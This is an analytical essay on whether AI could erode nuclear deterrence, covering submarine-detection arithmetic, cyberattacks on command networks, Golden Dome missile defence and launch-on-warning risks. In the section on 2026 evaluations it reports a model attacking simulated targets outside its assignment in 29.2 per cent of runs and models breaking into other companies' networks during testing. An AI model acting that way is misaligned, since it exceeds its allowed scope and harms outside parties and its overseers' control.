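Machine learning can recognize faint patterns in ocean noise better than older software, and it can monitor many arrays of underwater microphones at once. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, finds that it is the only technology in the debate that can improve detection, and that the gains are incremental. A detector sensitive enough to catch a quiet submarine will also pick up whales, fishing vessels and random noise, so navies must trade missed submarines against false alarms. Better software improves this tradeoff, but it cannot recover sound that never reached the microphones.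 Longer arrays and longer listening times collect more sound, but distortion by the sea limits how much they help. Stefanick notes that a tracking program can lose its target once false alarms become too dense, even with unlimited computing power. Software also has to learn how a rival's newest submarine sounds at patrol speed, and a navy may have few such recordings.

Active sonar sends out a pulse of sound and listens for the echo, so it can find a submarine that is making no noise. In the Yellow Sea, one type has a range of roughly 3.5 to 5 kilometers. A submarine can hear the pulse from much farther away than the sender can hear the echo, so the pulse reveals the sender's position and gives the submarine time to turn away. Machine learning can help distinguish the echo of a hull from that of a seabed ridge, but it doesn't make the pulse quieter. Being heard matters less to a navy defending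 its own waters.

A submarine's steel hull distorts the Earth's magnetic field, and an aircraft can detect the distortion at about 1 kilometer. Some advocates of quantum sensors claim that 6 kilometers is possible, but the distortion weakens with the cube of the distance, so that range would require a sensor 216 times as sensitive. *China's Undersea Strategy* (Horowitz, 2026) describes a Chinese test of a quantum sensor carried by a drone. Machine learning can filter out natural magnetic variation and the aircraft's own field. But a more sensitive sensor also picks up more wrecks and iron-bearing rock, and Stefanick expects decoys could fool it easily.

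Radar satellites search for the wake of a moving submarine, part of which can reach the surface and alter the pattern of waves. In Chinese simulations, the chance of detecting the wake dropped sharply when the submarine was slow or deep, when the wind was strong, or when the radar was as far away as a satellite. Missile submarines on patrol are normally both slow and deep. Machine learning might detect wakes that a human analyst would miss, but it would have to separate them from currents and the wakes of surface ships across millions of square kilometers. Stefanick found no evidence that a satellite could do this reliably. Lasers fired from orbit could penetrate the upper layer of the sea but not cloud, which covers the Taiwan Strait 50 to nearly 80 per cent of the time.

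A hunter can skip the search by waiting outside a port and following a submarine out, as American attack submarines did to Soviet boats in the Cold War. Passive sonar gives the direction of a sound but not its distance, so the follower has to maneuver to work out the distance. To do so reliably, it must be able to move faster than its target while staying quiet. Stefanick thinks the United States is very unlikely to regain, against Russia and China, the acoustic advantage that let it follow Soviet submarines.

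Uncrewed vessels would be cheaper for following submarines, and machine learning could supply some of a crew's navigation and judgment, but the vessels would still need enough energy for a long pursuit. A Chinese study calculated that an American design refitted with hydrogen–oxygen power could travel 2,780 kilometers at 9.3 kilometers an hour, which is about 12 days, while missile submarine patrols often last two months or more. Larger vessels may close this gap. Horowitz lists a Chinese craft about 40 meters long with a claimed range of 18,500 kilometers, or 83 days at the same speed. If that claim is right, endurance will soon stop being the obstacle, but long-range vessels usually run on diesel engines that a submarine could hear.

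Small vessels could instead follow a submarine in relays. Stefanick calculates that this would take about 100,000 vessels across 10 million square kilometers, because a replacement would always have to be within signaling range, which is roughly 10 kilometers.

### How many sensors a search would need

Suppose a country's submarines patrol 5 million square kilometers, somewhat more than the 3 million that Stefanick assumes for either Russia or China. A sensor that detects a submarine within 10 kilometers covers π × 10², or about 314 square kilometers. One look at the whole area then takes about 16,000 sensors. (Circles leave gaps between them, so complete coverage would take nearer 19,000.)

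| Detection range | Sensors for 5 million square kilometers | Sensors across a 250-kilometer strait |
|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 1.6 million | 125 |
| 5 km | 64,000 | 25 |
| 10 km | 16,000 | 13 |
| 20 km | 4,000 | 7 |
| 50 km | 640 | 3 |

Doubling the range cuts the number needed for the open area by a factor of four. The range depends on how loud the submarine is. In deep water, sound spreads in all directions and its intensity falls roughly with the square of the distance. A submarine that emits a tenth of the sound is then audible at 3.2 kilometers instead of 10, and the search needs 160,000 sensors. In shallow water the surface and the seabed confine the sound, so its intensity falls more slowly. The quieter submarine would be audible at only 1 kilometer, and the search would need 1.6 million. (Both figures ignore the sound that the water and seabed absorb.)

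By the same arithmetic, if machine learning let a sensor detect a signal half as strong, its range in deep water would rise from 10 to 14 kilometers and the number of sensors needed would fall to 8,000. Halving a submarine's noise would cancel the gain.

Deploying 16,000 sensors is possible. The international Argo program already keeps nearly 4,000 drifting oceanographic floats at sea. If a submarine sensor cost $100,000, a figure invented for illustration, 16,000 would cost $1.6 billion, less than one American attack submarine. If each sensor had a range of only 1 kilometer, the network would need 1.6 million sensors and cost $160 billion, and the sensors would need replacing as their batteries ran down. Cheaper sensors could therefore expose noisy submarines, which can be detected from farther away, long before quiet ones.

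The sensors would also have to report quickly and accurately. Argo floats surface about every ten days to send their data by satellite, which is far too slow to track a submarine. If 16,000 sensors each made one decision a minute, they would make 23 million decisions a day. An error rate of one in a million would then produce 23 false alarms a day, compared with perhaps five real submarines. Machine learning could probably lower that rate, and neighboring sensors could check one another if they could communicate.

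A strait is much easier to watch than an open sea. The Miyako Strait is about 250 kilometers wide, so 13 sensors with a range of 10 kilometers would span it, and halving that range would only double the number needed. But a line of sensors would detect each submarine only briefly as it crossed, and the hunter would then have to follow it. The line would also miss any submarine that never crossed it. A Chinese submarine could remain in the Bohai for an entire war if its only targets were in the northwestern United States.

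### The dispute over transparent oceans

Forecasts that submarines will become easy to find usually start from trends in sensors and computing. In *Transparent Oceans?* (2020), Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues judged that the oceans would probably become transparent by the 2050s, and that efforts to counter the new detection methods might fail. In 2025 David Stupples, an engineer at City St George's, University of London, wrote that AI could combine data from many kinds of sensor and predict where submarines would go, and that the oceans might become transparent by the 2030s.

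In a Chinese study of August 2025, engineers at a helicopter research institute designed an AI system that could cut a submarine's chance of escape to 5 per cent, according to the South China Morning Post. DW's *Could Chinese AI threaten Western submarines?* (2025) reports that the result came from computer simulations and raises the possibility that the study was psychological warfare. The figure also assumes that the hard parts of the problem have been solved. Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal of the Royal United Services Institute, cited by Asia Times, point out that it depends on layers of linked sensors and data on how the target sounds.

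Sceptics base their forecasts on how far a submarine's physical signal carries. Sanchez concludes on this basis that a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades, and Stefanick expects the submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years. The calculation above supports them for quiet submarines in the open ocean. Anyone who forecasts a threat from faster computing has to explain how detection ranges will grow, because neither cheaper satellites nor better software extends them on its own.

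Their conclusion is weaker for China. A summary of Sanchez's article limits the conclusion to submarine forces that are survivable now, and China's noisier boats may not qualify. Public research also underestimated American tracking of Soviet submarines. A forecast in decades assumes that research will continue at roughly its past speed. If AI greatly accelerated research, new sensors could arrive sooner than Sanchez expects, although they would still need a signal strong enough to detect.

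AI-assisted submarine detection is most plausible in coastal seas, where a government can lay cables, recharge uncrewed vessels and fly patrols. China is trying to build such a system, called Transparent Ocean. Horowitz describes five layers, from seabed sensors to satellites, with AI software to combine their data, but says that the system is still in development and that the difficulty of communicating underwater will limit it. Erickson (2026) judges that Chinese submarine hunting is improving near the coast but remains much weaker beyond the First Island Chain, the line of islands from Japan through Taiwan to the Philippines. The system would endanger American attack submarines in China's coastal waters, and so make China's own missile submarines safer. It would pose little threat to American missile submarines, which don't need to enter those waters.

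### Ways to stay hidden

The most direct countermeasure is a quieter submarine. Some experts think China's next class, the Type 096, could be as quiet as Russia's newest boats, and US naval researchers believe Russia is helping with its propulsion. Further quieting matters less once a submarine is quieter than the sea around it.

Decoys work against passive sonar because a recording of a real submarine can alone attract a hunter. Russia is developing the Surrogat, an uncrewed craft with a stated range of 1,400 kilometers that imitates a submarine and lays a false trail. Shallow water helps the deception by filtering out the high-pitched sounds that might expose it. A defender can also jam sensors with noise or cut the cables that connect them. In 2021 Norway found that someone had cut the cables of one of its undersea surveillance networks.

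In protected waters, which navies call bastions, an attacker searching for missile submarines is also at risk. If the attacker has a 1 per cent chance each day of finding the missile submarine and the defender has a 3 per cent chance of finding the attacker, the defender succeeds first about three times in four. The defender can improve those odds with more sensors and make the search more dangerous with minefields. If an attack submarine is already trailing a missile submarine, the missile submarine's captain can lead it across the defender's sensors. However, a bastion requires ships that could fight elsewhere, and it narrows the area the attacker has to search. The Bohai covers only about 80,000 square kilometers, which 250 sensors with a range of 10 kilometers would roughly cover if an attacker could place them there.

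A state could base missile submarines in a large lake, which hostile submarines could not enter. Lake Baikal in Siberia covers about 31,500 square kilometers and is more than 1,600 meters deep. An attacker could not easily plant sensors in it but could try to destroy everything in the lake at once. If one warhead sank any submarine within 5 kilometers, covering Baikal would take about 400. China's largest lake, Qinghai, covers only about 4,500 square kilometers, so about 60 warheads would be enough. Most of it is also less than 30 meters deep. A government would have to build its submarines on the shore or carry them there in sections. No state has openly adopted lake patrols, although North Korea said in 2022 that it had fired a missile from beneath a reservoir.

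### Striking every submarine at once

Before a disarming strike, the attacker would have to find every submarine at sea. Stefanick sets out a simple search in which ten American attack submarines hunt five missile submarines across 3 million square kilometers. Each missile submarine stays in its own area of 600,000 square kilometers, and the Americans know the boundaries and send two attack submarines to each area. An attack submarine moving at 10 kilometers an hour with a detection range of 10 kilometers sweeps 200 square kilometers an hour, so two need 1,500 hours, or about 62 days, to cover the area once.

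A missile submarine may move into water that the hunters have already searched, so its chance of detection by then is only about 63 per cent. The chance that the hunters have found all five submarines is about 10 per cent, rising to about 77 per cent after half a year. These figures assume no decoys, false alarms or defenders. The ten hunters are also a fifth of an American fleet of about 50, which would have many other tasks in a war.

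The attacker must also keep contact with each submarine after finding it. A follower that radios its position risks discovery, so commanders ashore may not know whether every follower is still in place when the strike is due. They could set the time in advance and accept the risk that some had lost their targets. If each follower had a 90 per cent chance of holding contact, all five would do so only 59 per cent of the time. Postponing the strike at sea would also mean postponing the strike on land, since an attack on either force would warn the other.

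An attacker could instead sink the submarines one at a time during a conventional war. Missile submarines on patrol keep radio silence, so the country that owns them might not notice the first loss for days. Once it did, it could send out its remaining submarines, disperse its missile trucks and threaten to use its nuclear weapons while it still had them. It might make that threat even if the attacker never meant to sink its missile submarines, because American submarines hunting Chinese attack submarines, for example, could sink one by mistake.

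A disarming attack is much easier against a country with only one submarine at sea. Britain has no nuclear weapons on land or aircraft, so an attacker could disarm it by following its single patrolling boat and bombing the others in port. Against China, an attacker might avoid having to follow submarines at sea by choosing a day like 8 March 2026. Such a day would be less likely in a crisis, when Chinese leaders would have good reason to send their submarines out, and a single Type 094 that escaped would carry 12 missiles.

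## Nuclear command networks, missile defence and AI

A missile that survives a first strike protects its owner only if someone can order its launch and it gets past the other side's defences. An attacker who could not find every Chinese submarine or missile truck might still hope to escape retaliation by cutting the surviving weapons off from their leaders or by shooting them down in flight, and AI could help with either.

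### The path of a launch order

A nuclear command network consists of the sensors, communications and people through which a government orders and carries out a nuclear launch. Most nuclear states follow a similar process. Satellites and radars detect a possible attack, and officers at a warning center judge whether it is real. The leader consults advisers, proves his identity and chooses a plan. Crews then receive the order and check that it is genuine before they fire. Most of these links have backups. The United States, for example, can send an order by landline, satellite and several kinds of radio, and it keeps aircraft that can relay one to submarines if the ground stations are destroyed.

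Cyberattacks usually disable equipment without destroying it. In December 2015 hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and the utilities restored it within about six hours by sending crews to work the switches by hand. On the morning of Russia's invasion in February 2022, an attack on the satellite company Viasat knocked out tens of thousands of modems across Europe. Replacing them took weeks, but Ukraine's army switched to other communication links and kept fighting.

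How long a cyberattack must disable a command network depends on what the attacker wants to prevent. An hour would be enough to stop China from launching its silo missiles on warning, because American missiles would land within about half an hour. Weapons that survive the strike could be launched after a much longer outage, since a submarine that loses contact for a day still has its missiles when contact returns. The attacker therefore has to find and destroy the surviving weapons before the network recovers, and the cyberattack does little to help him find them.

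The earlier example of five missile submarines shows how little a temporary outage would help an attacker. If each American follower had a 90 per cent chance of keeping contact, there was a 41 per cent chance that at least one submarine would escape. If a cyberattack also had a 5 per cent chance of permanently cutting off the surviving submarines, the chance of retaliation would fall only to 39 per cent. To reduce it to 0.4 per cent, the attacker would need a 99 per cent chance of permanently cutting them off. A cyberattack could also reveal the planned strike. If Chinese engineers noticed the intrusion a week early, Beijing could disperse its launchers and send its submarines to sea.

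Killing a country's leaders is the older way to stop them from ordering a nuclear launch. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* warns that the AI-assisted intelligence used for the opening strikes on Iran in February 2026 is moving into nuclear planning. Those strikes killed the supreme leader and many senior commanders, but Iranian crews still fired back.

### What the 2026 evaluations measured

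The UK government's AI Security Institute tests whether AI models can take over simulated computer networks. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete one of these tests, a 32-step attack on a fictional company, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. In September the Institute reported on an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with its cyber safeguards switched off. According to The Next Web, the model carried out a simulated attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for an earlier OpenAI model. A commander would have reason to worry that such a tool might break into a nuclear network it had not been told to attack.

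On 1 September OpenAI classified Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. Under the company's 2025 framework, a model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a system given only a general goal. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed incidents in which their models broke into other companies' networks during internal testing.

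None of this closely resembles an attack on nuclear command. The Institute's range had no defenders trying to expel the intruder and no penalty for setting off alarms, and the companies the models broke into were ordinary businesses. A nuclear command network uses specialized equipment that outsiders can't buy and practice on, and an attack would have to disable every channel at a chosen minute, perhaps after the intruder had hidden for months. Succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts is enough for a thief, who can move on to the next target, but an attacker preparing a disarming strike may get only one attempt, since a failure would put the other side on alert. Even so, the public tests are a poor guide to what models will be able to do in 2030, and governments may have run more realistic tests in secret.

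### Isolated networks and delegated authority

Many parts of a command network have no connection to the internet, so an attacker cannot use an AI model to break into them directly from abroad. He has to get his software inside, and afterwards he may be unable to control it or learn whether it is working. Isolated systems can still be damaged. Around 2009 malicious software reached the isolated control system of Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz and wrecked about a thousand centrifuges, but that operation took years to prepare, and Iran soon replaced the machines.

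Modern equipment may be more exposed to hacking than the equipment it replaces. The US Air Force ran part of its missile command system with eight-inch floppy disks until 2019, and few hackers had ever seen the computers that read them. Newer systems are easier to maintain but contain more software and more connections. But defenders can also use AI, and they have the advantage of owning the code they want to search for flaws. In War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), the analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp say the Pentagon is introducing AI into the cybersecurity of nuclear command, but that the use of AI in nuclear operations is "clearly taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence and office work.

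A government can also arrange for its forces to retaliate if its leaders are killed or cut off. In the late 1950s Eisenhower gave some American commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons if an attack cut them off from the president. Each British missile submarine carries a sealed letter from the prime minister telling the captain what to do if a nuclear attack has wiped out the government. The Soviet Union built the Perimeter command system for the same purpose. An attacker who plans to block the launch order must allow for such arrangements without knowing their details.

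Delegating launch authority has its own danger, because a captain who wrongly believes his capital has been destroyed could start a nuclear war. China's leaders have preferred tight political control, which lowers that risk but makes China's deterrent more dependent on its command network than Britain's is. A growing threat to the network therefore gives them a reason to loosen control.

### Human control and the Chinese ship

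In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Scharre and Depp call this a valuable first step, but the statement is not binding and has no means of verification. It also covers only the decision itself, and governments could use AI in most of the steps leading up to it. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* argues that this is the less understood problem, and that AI in sensors and intelligence may give leaders false confidence in what they are told. SIPRI (2026) also found concerns in Chinese technical journals that AI could weaken nuclear deterrence and speed up escalation.

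In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an AI error nearly led US forces to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East. CNN first reported the incident in September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), and Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* gives a detailed summary. An analyst at a US special operations command in Hawaii asked a chatbot to examine intelligence about the ship. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. The analyst then used AI to write up the finding as a standard intelligence report, which other officials treated as ordinary intelligence. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and aircraft were already in the air, when officials checked the report more closely and found the mistake.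 One of CNN's sources said that it "almost started a war."

Biddle writes that the incident could have led to human extinction, but that claim goes well beyond the evidence. CNN relied on anonymous officials, the operation did not involve nuclear weapons, and boarding one ship need not have led to war. The incident's relevance to nuclear command is narrower. Humans made every decision, as the 2024 statement requires for nuclear weapons, yet they came close to acting on a machine's error because the finished report looked like any other. They had time to check again, whereas a leader who has to decide whether to fire before enemy missiles land may have only a few minutes.

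### Golden Dome

Golden Dome is the American program to defend the whole country against missile attack. Trump ordered it in January 2025 and said it would cost $175 billion and take less than three years. MeriTalk's *Sen King* reports that by March 2026 General Michael Guetlein, who runs the program, expected it to cost $185 billion and take until 2035.

The first stage, due by 2028, is much smaller than the system Trump ordered. Guetlein said in September that it would protect against "a coercive decapitation or rogue nation attack," meaning a small strike on American leaders or an attack by a state such as North Korea. Defense Daily's *NORTHCOM's JTF-Gold Helping Set Up Defensive Cyber for Golden Dome* suggests this stage might consist largely of the existing interceptors in Alaska, plus some shorter-range batteries and extra protection for Washington and Strategic Command, which runs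 the nuclear forces.

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates costs for Congress, put the cost of a system that meets Trump's order at about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. CBO based the estimate on its own design because the Pentagon has not published one. According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon rebuffed repeated requests for Golden Dome brief* (2026), the program's office repeatedly refused to brief CBO on its plans. Guetlein says the estimate does not reflect what he is building. Todd Harrison of the American Enterprise Institute has projected costs from $250 billion to $2.4 trillion, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*.

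Most of the disagreement concerns interceptors in orbit. A missile's engines burn for only three to five minutes, so an interceptor must already be close by, in a low orbit, to hit it in that time. Satellites in low orbit constantly circle the Earth, so few are over any given launch site at one time. CBO's design, which TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome* describes in detail, needs 7,800 satellites to keep 20 within reach, enough for two shots at each of ten missiles. Each satellite would cost $22 million and last about five years, so the Space Force would have to launch about 30,000 over 20 years.

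Without the space interceptors, CBO's total would fall to $448 billion. Guetlein told lawmakers that he will not produce them if he cannot do so affordably (Defense One, 2026). Work on them continues for now. In April the Space Force announced contracts worth up to $3.2 billion with 12 companies. According to Reuters' *SpaceX, others cut from Golden Dome software contracts, Bloomberg News reports*, the Pentagon dropped several of these companies from parts of the competition after the first milestone.

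### Ten surviving missiles

CBO expects that Russia or China could overwhelm its design with their current forces. But as Warsaw Pact analysts noted in the 1980s, a shield might still stop the missiles that survived a first strike. Suppose ten missiles survive, the defender fires them all, and the attacker's shield has a 90 per cent chance of stopping each one. On average one missile gets through, and if those chances are independent, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent.

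| Missiles that survive and launch | Chance that none gets through if the shield stops each with probability 0.9 | With probability 0.99 | With probability 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 35% | 90% | 99% |
| 30 | 4% | 74% | 97% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 37% | 90% |

The attacker would need a shield that stopped each missile with a probability of 0.9996 to have a 99.6 per cent chance of stopping all ten. The United States has 44 interceptors against intercontinental missiles, in Alaska and California, and they have hit their targets in somewhat more than half of their tests since 1999. If each had an even chance of hitting, four fired at the same missile would stop it 94 per cent of the time, and the 44 could cover 11 missiles. The chance of stopping all ten would then be about 52 per cent. Even that figure assumes that the interceptors fail independently, but a design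 flaw or a sensor error could make all four miss together.

A missile shield this unreliable would not make a first strike safe, but it would still alarm a rival. If ten Chinese missiles survived a first strike and faced no shield, retaliation would be nearly certain. If a shield cut that to an even chance, Chinese planners would have to consider how much further a better shield might reduce it.

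### Decoys, more missiles and other routes

A light balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead outside the atmosphere, because there is no air to slow it. A missile can release balloons with its warhead, so the defence must either tell them apart or shoot at everything. If each of the ten missiles released one warhead and five convincing decoys, the defence would face 60 objects and would need 240 interceptors to fire four at each. Machine learning could compare how the objects spin, cool and reflect radar, and might detect differences that people miss. But a perfect decoy would defeat it, as it would in tracking trucks. The rival can also keep its best decoys secret until it uses them, so the software has no examples to learn from.

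Interceptors in orbit would avoid this problem by hitting a missile before it released anything, which would also destroy all of its warheads at once. A DF-41 probably carries three warheads, so ten missiles that got past the space interceptors would release 30. A defence with a 90 per cent chance of stopping each warhead would have only a 4 per cent chance of stopping all 30.

A rival can also build more missiles. In CBO's design, each additional missile that the shield must engage at the same moment requires about 780 more satellites, which would cost about $17 billion and need replacing every five years. The number of satellites may be higher. *There's Not Enough Money in the World for Trump's Golden Dome* (Wilkins, 2026) cites an American Physical Society panel that put it at 1,600 or more for modern solid-fuel missiles, the type that China carries on trucks. A missile costs far less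 than $17 billion, so CBO's design fails the cost test that Nitze set for the Strategic Defense Initiative.

The comparison is closer if the attacker can strike first. If it destroys 95 per cent of its rival's launchers, the rival has to build 20 more for one to survive. If a missile and its launcher cost $100 million, a figure invented for illustration, that extra survivor would cost $2 billion, still far less than $17 billion. But if AI made the satellites ten times cheaper, as Pimpale expects for military equipment in general, the two sides would be spending similar amounts. The saving would have to come from building the satellites, because CBO already assumes low launch prices and launches make up less than 5 per cent of the cost of its space interceptors.

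Some weapons would avoid the space interceptors. Cruise missiles fly low and have no long boost phase, and Russia is developing a nuclear-powered torpedo that could cross an ocean. A shield over the United States would not protect Japan or Guam, which China's DF-26 missiles can reach. A rival could also shoot down the satellites about to pass over its launch sites, or attack the network that connects the shield's sensors to its interceptors. AI that is good at breaking into networks could therefore help a state retaliate as well as help its enemy disarm it. The American military plans to have initial cyber protection for Golden Dome by the end of 2026, according to Defense Daily.

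American planners use the term "left of launch" for stopping missiles before they take off, through cyberattack, sabotage or strikes on launchers. The New Republic traces its public use to a 2014 memo by the heads of the Army and Navy. A Pentagon review in 2019 treated such attacks as part of missile defence, and Laura Grego of the Union of Concerned Scientists objected that this amounted to a first-strike capability. The New Republic credits these methods with spoiling North Korean missile tests under Obama, although poor engineering could also explain the failures, and North Korea had working intercontinental missiles by 2017. Chinese officials who found American software in a launch system would not be able to tell whether the United States meant it for a crisis with a small state or for a disarming strike on China.

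### Why the fear of losing command leads to launch on warning

A government that doubts it could give a launch order after an attack has a reason to give it before the attack lands. The United States and Russia have long kept this option, and China is now preparing it. The option protects silo missiles and removes much of the benefit of striking the leadership first, but it also means that a false alarm could start a nuclear war. Leaders would have less than the missile's flight time of 10 to 30 minutes to decide, because detecting the attack, assessing it and sending the order would take up part of that time.

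AI could reduce false alarms and give leaders a few more minutes to decide, but it would not necessarily make a mistaken launch less likely, because leaders trust a good warning system more. Suppose a system detects every real attack but gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. In ordinary times, when the daily chance of an attack might be one in a million, almost every alarm would be false, and a sensible leader would wait. In a severe crisis, the daily chance might be one in 1,000, and an alarm would be about as likely to be true as false.

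If AI cut false alarms to one day in 10,000, an alarm in the same crisis would be about 91 per cent likely to be real. A leader who would fire only if he were at least 90 per cent sure would have waited under the old system, but would fire under the new one. The new system would have about a 0.3 per cent chance of giving a false alarm over a 30-day crisis, so his risk of launching by mistake would rise from zero to 0.3 per cent, even though he had judged the odds correctly. A leader who overrated the system would run a larger risk. The New Republic reports that Rhombus Power, which sells prediction software to the US Air Force, got about 25,000 of its 32,000 predictions right in 2023, or 78 per cent.

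If an American threat to its command network or a larger American missile shield led China to adopt launch on warning, both countries would face a greater risk of accidental nuclear war. An added risk of 0.1 per cent a year, for example, would total about 2 per cent over 20 years. On the earlier scale, where nuclear devastation is a loss of 100, each side's expected loss would be 2. An American government would have to weigh that loss against whatever it hoped to gain from either step.

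China has safer ways to protect its ability to retaliate. It could add buried cables and mobile command posts, put more submarines at sea, or build its own version of Perimeter. These measures take money and years, whereas a government can change its launch policy in a day. Protecting American leaders might reduce the same pressure in Washington. If a few missiles could not kill the president and his successors, he would have less reason to fire on an uncertain warning. Golden Dome's first stage could have that effect without threatening China's deterrent much, but Chinese planners are unlikely to assume it will stay that small. Trump's order calls for a defence against every missile power, and a Chinese force designed for the 2028 version could be too small by 2035.

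## A lagging state that expects AI to disarm it

A lagging state cannot wait to find out whether its rival's AI will be able to disarm it, because new silos and submarines take years to build. Its leaders have to guess early, and experts disagree about whether AI could end mutual vulnerability. Their guess affects the chance of war even if it is wrong, because a government that mistakenly expects to lose its deterrent has the same motive to attack as one that expects it correctly.

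### Fearon's case that mutual vulnerability will last

James Fearon, who set out the commitment problem in 1995, argues that a state could escape mutual vulnerability only with a reliable disarming strike or a near-perfect defence, and that AI is unlikely to provide either. He intends the argument to cover everything from today's models to superintelligence. His essay appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a RAND collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025).

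Fearon's main reason is that thousands of uncertain steps have to go right in a disarming strike. Nobody can rehearse the strike against the real target. A national air traffic system is also very complex, but engineers can watch it run every day and correct it. Simulations of a first strike depend on guesses about the enemy's decoys, procedures and luck. AI might improve those simulations, but Fearon points out that it would be hard to tell an improved forecast from a misleading one.

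Suppose a plan has 1,000 steps and each must succeed. If each step works 99.9 per cent of the time, the whole plan works 37 per cent of the time. If each step works 99.99 per cent of the time, the plan works 90 per cent of the time. To reach the 99.6 per cent confidence that an attacker needed in the earlier model, each step would have to work 99.9996 per cent of the time. Real planners would add backups, but these help only if they fail independently, which the planners could not confirm without a full test.

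Fearon also describes defences that need no advanced technology. If a general chooses a move by tossing a coin in a private room, an AI cannot predict the move because it cannot get the information that would determine the toss. But a satellite can still see which way a launcher turns, so random movement protects a launcher mainly when the attacker sometimes loses sight of it.

He also suggests that a state facing a very good missile shield could smuggle small nuclear weapons into its rival's territory in advance, or hide them on the seabed or in orbit. Smugglers move huge volumes of drugs across guarded borders, and Ukraine trucked drones to Russian bomber bases. This is a good argument against expecting a perfect shield, but it would be a dreadful policy. Hidden weapons deter only if the rival believes they exist, and announcing them would start a search and perhaps a war. China would also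 have to entrust some warheads to agents abroad, though it keeps most of them in storage so that its leaders can control them.

Fearon is not sure what could be done if an AI could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders, though he doubts that nuclear weapons would then be among the five most pressing problems. He objects to arguments that grant AI any power the laws of physics allow, because no policy could hold up against such arguments.

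He then asks what a state could gain from a large AI lead if its rival kept its deterrent. Before nuclear weapons, he writes, a war between great powers was like a wrestling match, which the bigger, more skilful side usually won. Between nuclear powers it is more like an auction in which each side bids the risk of nuclear war it will accept, so a weaker state that cares more can win. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, yet the United States has not been able to make it give up its weapons. But a government that believes its rival is about to disarm it will think its survival is at stake, and will accept a very high risk of nuclear war.

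Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, reached a similar conclusion in an interview with the careers organization 80,000 Hours. They stress how much leaders would have to take on trust. An attacker could not test its malicious software on the other side's real command network, because the test might look like the start of the strike. If advisers told a president that an AI had located every Chinese nuclear weapon, he would have no way to check before launching hundreds of warheads.

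Winter-Levy points to a disagreement about what counts as a successful first strike. Most academic specialists think a first strike is pointless if even a tenth of the enemy's weapons survive. American policy has long followed a different idea, damage limitation, which treats losing two cities as far better than losing twenty. A leader who accepts that idea might launch a strike that he expects to leave five of 300 weapons intact. The specialists' stricter standard therefore restrains only leaders who share it, and a lagging state has to consider that its rival's leaders may not.

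### The case that a wide AI lead could end it

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the boldest claim on the other side in a 2024 essay. According to Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, he expects superintelligent AI to find a rival's nuclear weapons with better sensors and disable them with billions of tiny autonomous drones. The drones would have to reach silos, garrisons and submerged submarines at about the same time. This is the coordination problem Fearon describes, with far more parts to coordinate.

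Goldstein and Salib take the possibility seriously without endorsing it. They note that nuclear weapons are old technology and aren't on a network, so nobody can hack them directly. But they think that if Aschenbrenner were right, the state with AGI would soon be the only effective nuclear power and could demand tribute or annex territory. They also point out that even if a lagging state kept its deterrent, its rival could win proxy wars almost at will.

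Pimpale's cost argument, introduced above for satellites and launchers, gives the most concrete account of how a lead in AI could enable a disarming strike. He starts from the cost test that Nitze applied to missile defence. If a new missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, the defender goes broke first. If AI cut the cost of an interceptor to $100,000, the defender would have the cost advantage. Pimpale imagines about 100,000 interceptors in orbit, funded from a normal superpower defence budget. He thinks only the United States and China could attempt any of this, since Russia has no significant AI industry.

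Pimpale's example requires a much larger saving than he forecasts. It cuts the interceptor's price a hundredfold, from $10 million to $100,000. The tenfold cut he forecasts would only bring it down to $1 million, the same price as the missile. The threefold or fourfold cut that his evidence makes plausible would leave it at $2.5 million to $3.3 million. These prices are his illustration, not real ones, but the gap shows how far AI would have to cut costs for the argument to hold.

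It also depends on the lagging state's costs staying where they are. In the longer version of his argument, Pimpale puts the American lead over China at about seven months. If China had the same tools seven months later, its missiles would get cheaper too, long before anyone had put 100,000 interceptors in orbit. Pimpale expects the lead to grow, because better AI can speed up research on the next generation, and because governments may stop the leaks of ideas that currently keep companies close together. Whether he is right matters more than how capable the best models become. Two states that reached superintelligence a few months apart could still deter each other, while a state with merely good AI might, given enough years, disarm a rival that had none.

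### Deterrents that buy time

The forum essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* takes a position between these two. It argues that deterrence survived the missile age partly because progress was slow. Had the United States acquired a full force of intercontinental missiles in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers, it would have been strongly tempted to strike before the Soviets could respond. AI could compress decades of military research into a much shorter time. The lagging state's existing arsenal would still make the leading state hesitate, and the lagging state could use that time to improve its forces, but only if it had AI of its own.

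The author thinks China would probably keep its deterrent even if the United States won the race to AGI, because it has a domestic AI industry and could adapt in time. Russia has far more warheads than China but almost no ability to compete in AI, so the author expects it to lose influence until nuclear weapons are all it has left, and perhaps to collapse politically as the Soviet Union did. Smaller nuclear states, in the author's view, would be easier to disarm and to pressure economically.

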